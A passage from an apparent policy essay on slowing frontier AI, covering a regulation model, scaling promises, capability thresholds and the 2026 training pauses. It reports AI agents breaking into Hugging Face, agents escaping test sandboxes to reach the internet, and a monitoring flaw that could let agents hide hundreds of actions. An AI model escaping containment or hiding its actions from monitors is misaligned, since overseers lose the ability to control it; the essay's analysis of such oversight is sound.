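The speed limit is also the only one of these robust rules that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. With the others, the regulator might want to change the rule once the technology had spread or the firm had revealed something about itself, and the firm could anticipate this and act accordingly.

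Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a firm can stop expanding its use of a technology but can never scale it back, and that the regulator can't order it to. This assumption fits published weights, but not the hosted models that Anthropic withdrew in June, or a bank that rehires its staff. If the firm can scale back, the second column of the table applies instead of the first, and the cap should be looser. Many uses of AI fall between these cases, because scaling back is possible but gets harder with time. A rule for those uses would have to limit how long a technology stays in use without a fallback, as well as its scale.

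The model also assumes one firm with no foreign rival. It leaves out sudden thresholds, because its benefits and harms change smoothly with scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that the right level for the limit, who should set it and how to enforce it are open questions.

They also judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was limited, so their judgement may still be right. But the break-in illustrates why a safe record is weak evidence when a technology is changing quickly.

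### Promises to stop

A laboratory can also promise to stop if a model fails a particular test. The promise costs almost nothing until a model fails, and the laboratory makes it before it has a finished model to sell. But stopping would still be a response to a warning, so the promise protects only against dangers that the test detects in time. The laboratory also has to keep the promise when doing so becomes expensive.

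Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened that promise, and under the revised policy it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reason for the exception is that a company that pauses alone may achieve nothing except falling behind less careful rivals. But companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so the exception applies when the promise would matter most.

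On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by its chief executive and its president, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. This reverses the burden of proof, so an inconclusive test would stop a laboratory that could have continued if it had only promised to stop after a failure. The difference will matter more as models become too capable for the tests to assess.

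OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is hard to game by choosing favourable tasks, and it improves fairly smoothly from one model to the next. Dangerous abilities may not improve as smoothly, so a model could cross the threshold that matters before it reaches the perplexity limit. For the first limit, OpenAI wants developers to show that people can still monitor what the model does. Amodei also wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would let a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposes no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

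### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's two pauses were responses to warnings, since both followed incidents with its own models. Heath reports that the company shifted resources towards safety during the August pause. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During those days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI could learn about these failures without years of waiting or public use because it could provoke them in a setting it controlled.

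Outsiders had less chance to check the results. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

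Between the two pauses, the four largest laboratories publicly endorsed slower development, all within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). An endorsement does not commit a company to a date or an amount of slowing, and the company can drop it without announcing anything.

Anthropic's delay of its next flagship model comes closest to acting before a warning, because no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic had, however, already disclosed several intrusions by its own models. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safeguards in January. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred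 others.

Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research on making the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to examine each new model. If a laboratory produced a much better model every four months and could do nothing useful on the next one while it waited, a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to six or seven months. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using older models.

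Critics doubt that any of this is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because the case for slowing down instead of stopping assumes that safety is achievable in the time gained. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

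All these steps were easy to undo. OpenAI restarted its training in less than two weeks, Anthropic can begin its own whenever it chooses, and employees can return to their old teams. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The premise that holding back can be reversed with little loss therefore looks sound for a pause of a few weeks that one company controls. OpenAI says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but gives no figure, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it has recovered. These pauses provide little evidence about a year-long delay, or one that binds a whole country while others continue.

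A restraint that is easy to undo also protects less. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and Anthropic rewrote its own promise to pause. Anthropic also went public in November, raising 81.3 billion dollars, according to UA.News, and its new shareholders may be less patient with a long delay. Amodei concludes that only a law can ensure companies comply.

A law would be harder to undo, both for companies that wanted to abandon the restraint and for a government that later found it unnecessary. How much harder would depend on the law's design. The proposed waiting period would expire unless an agency extended it, so officials would have to justify continuing it. The ban on supersonic flight had no expiry date, so it lasted until someone acted to end it.
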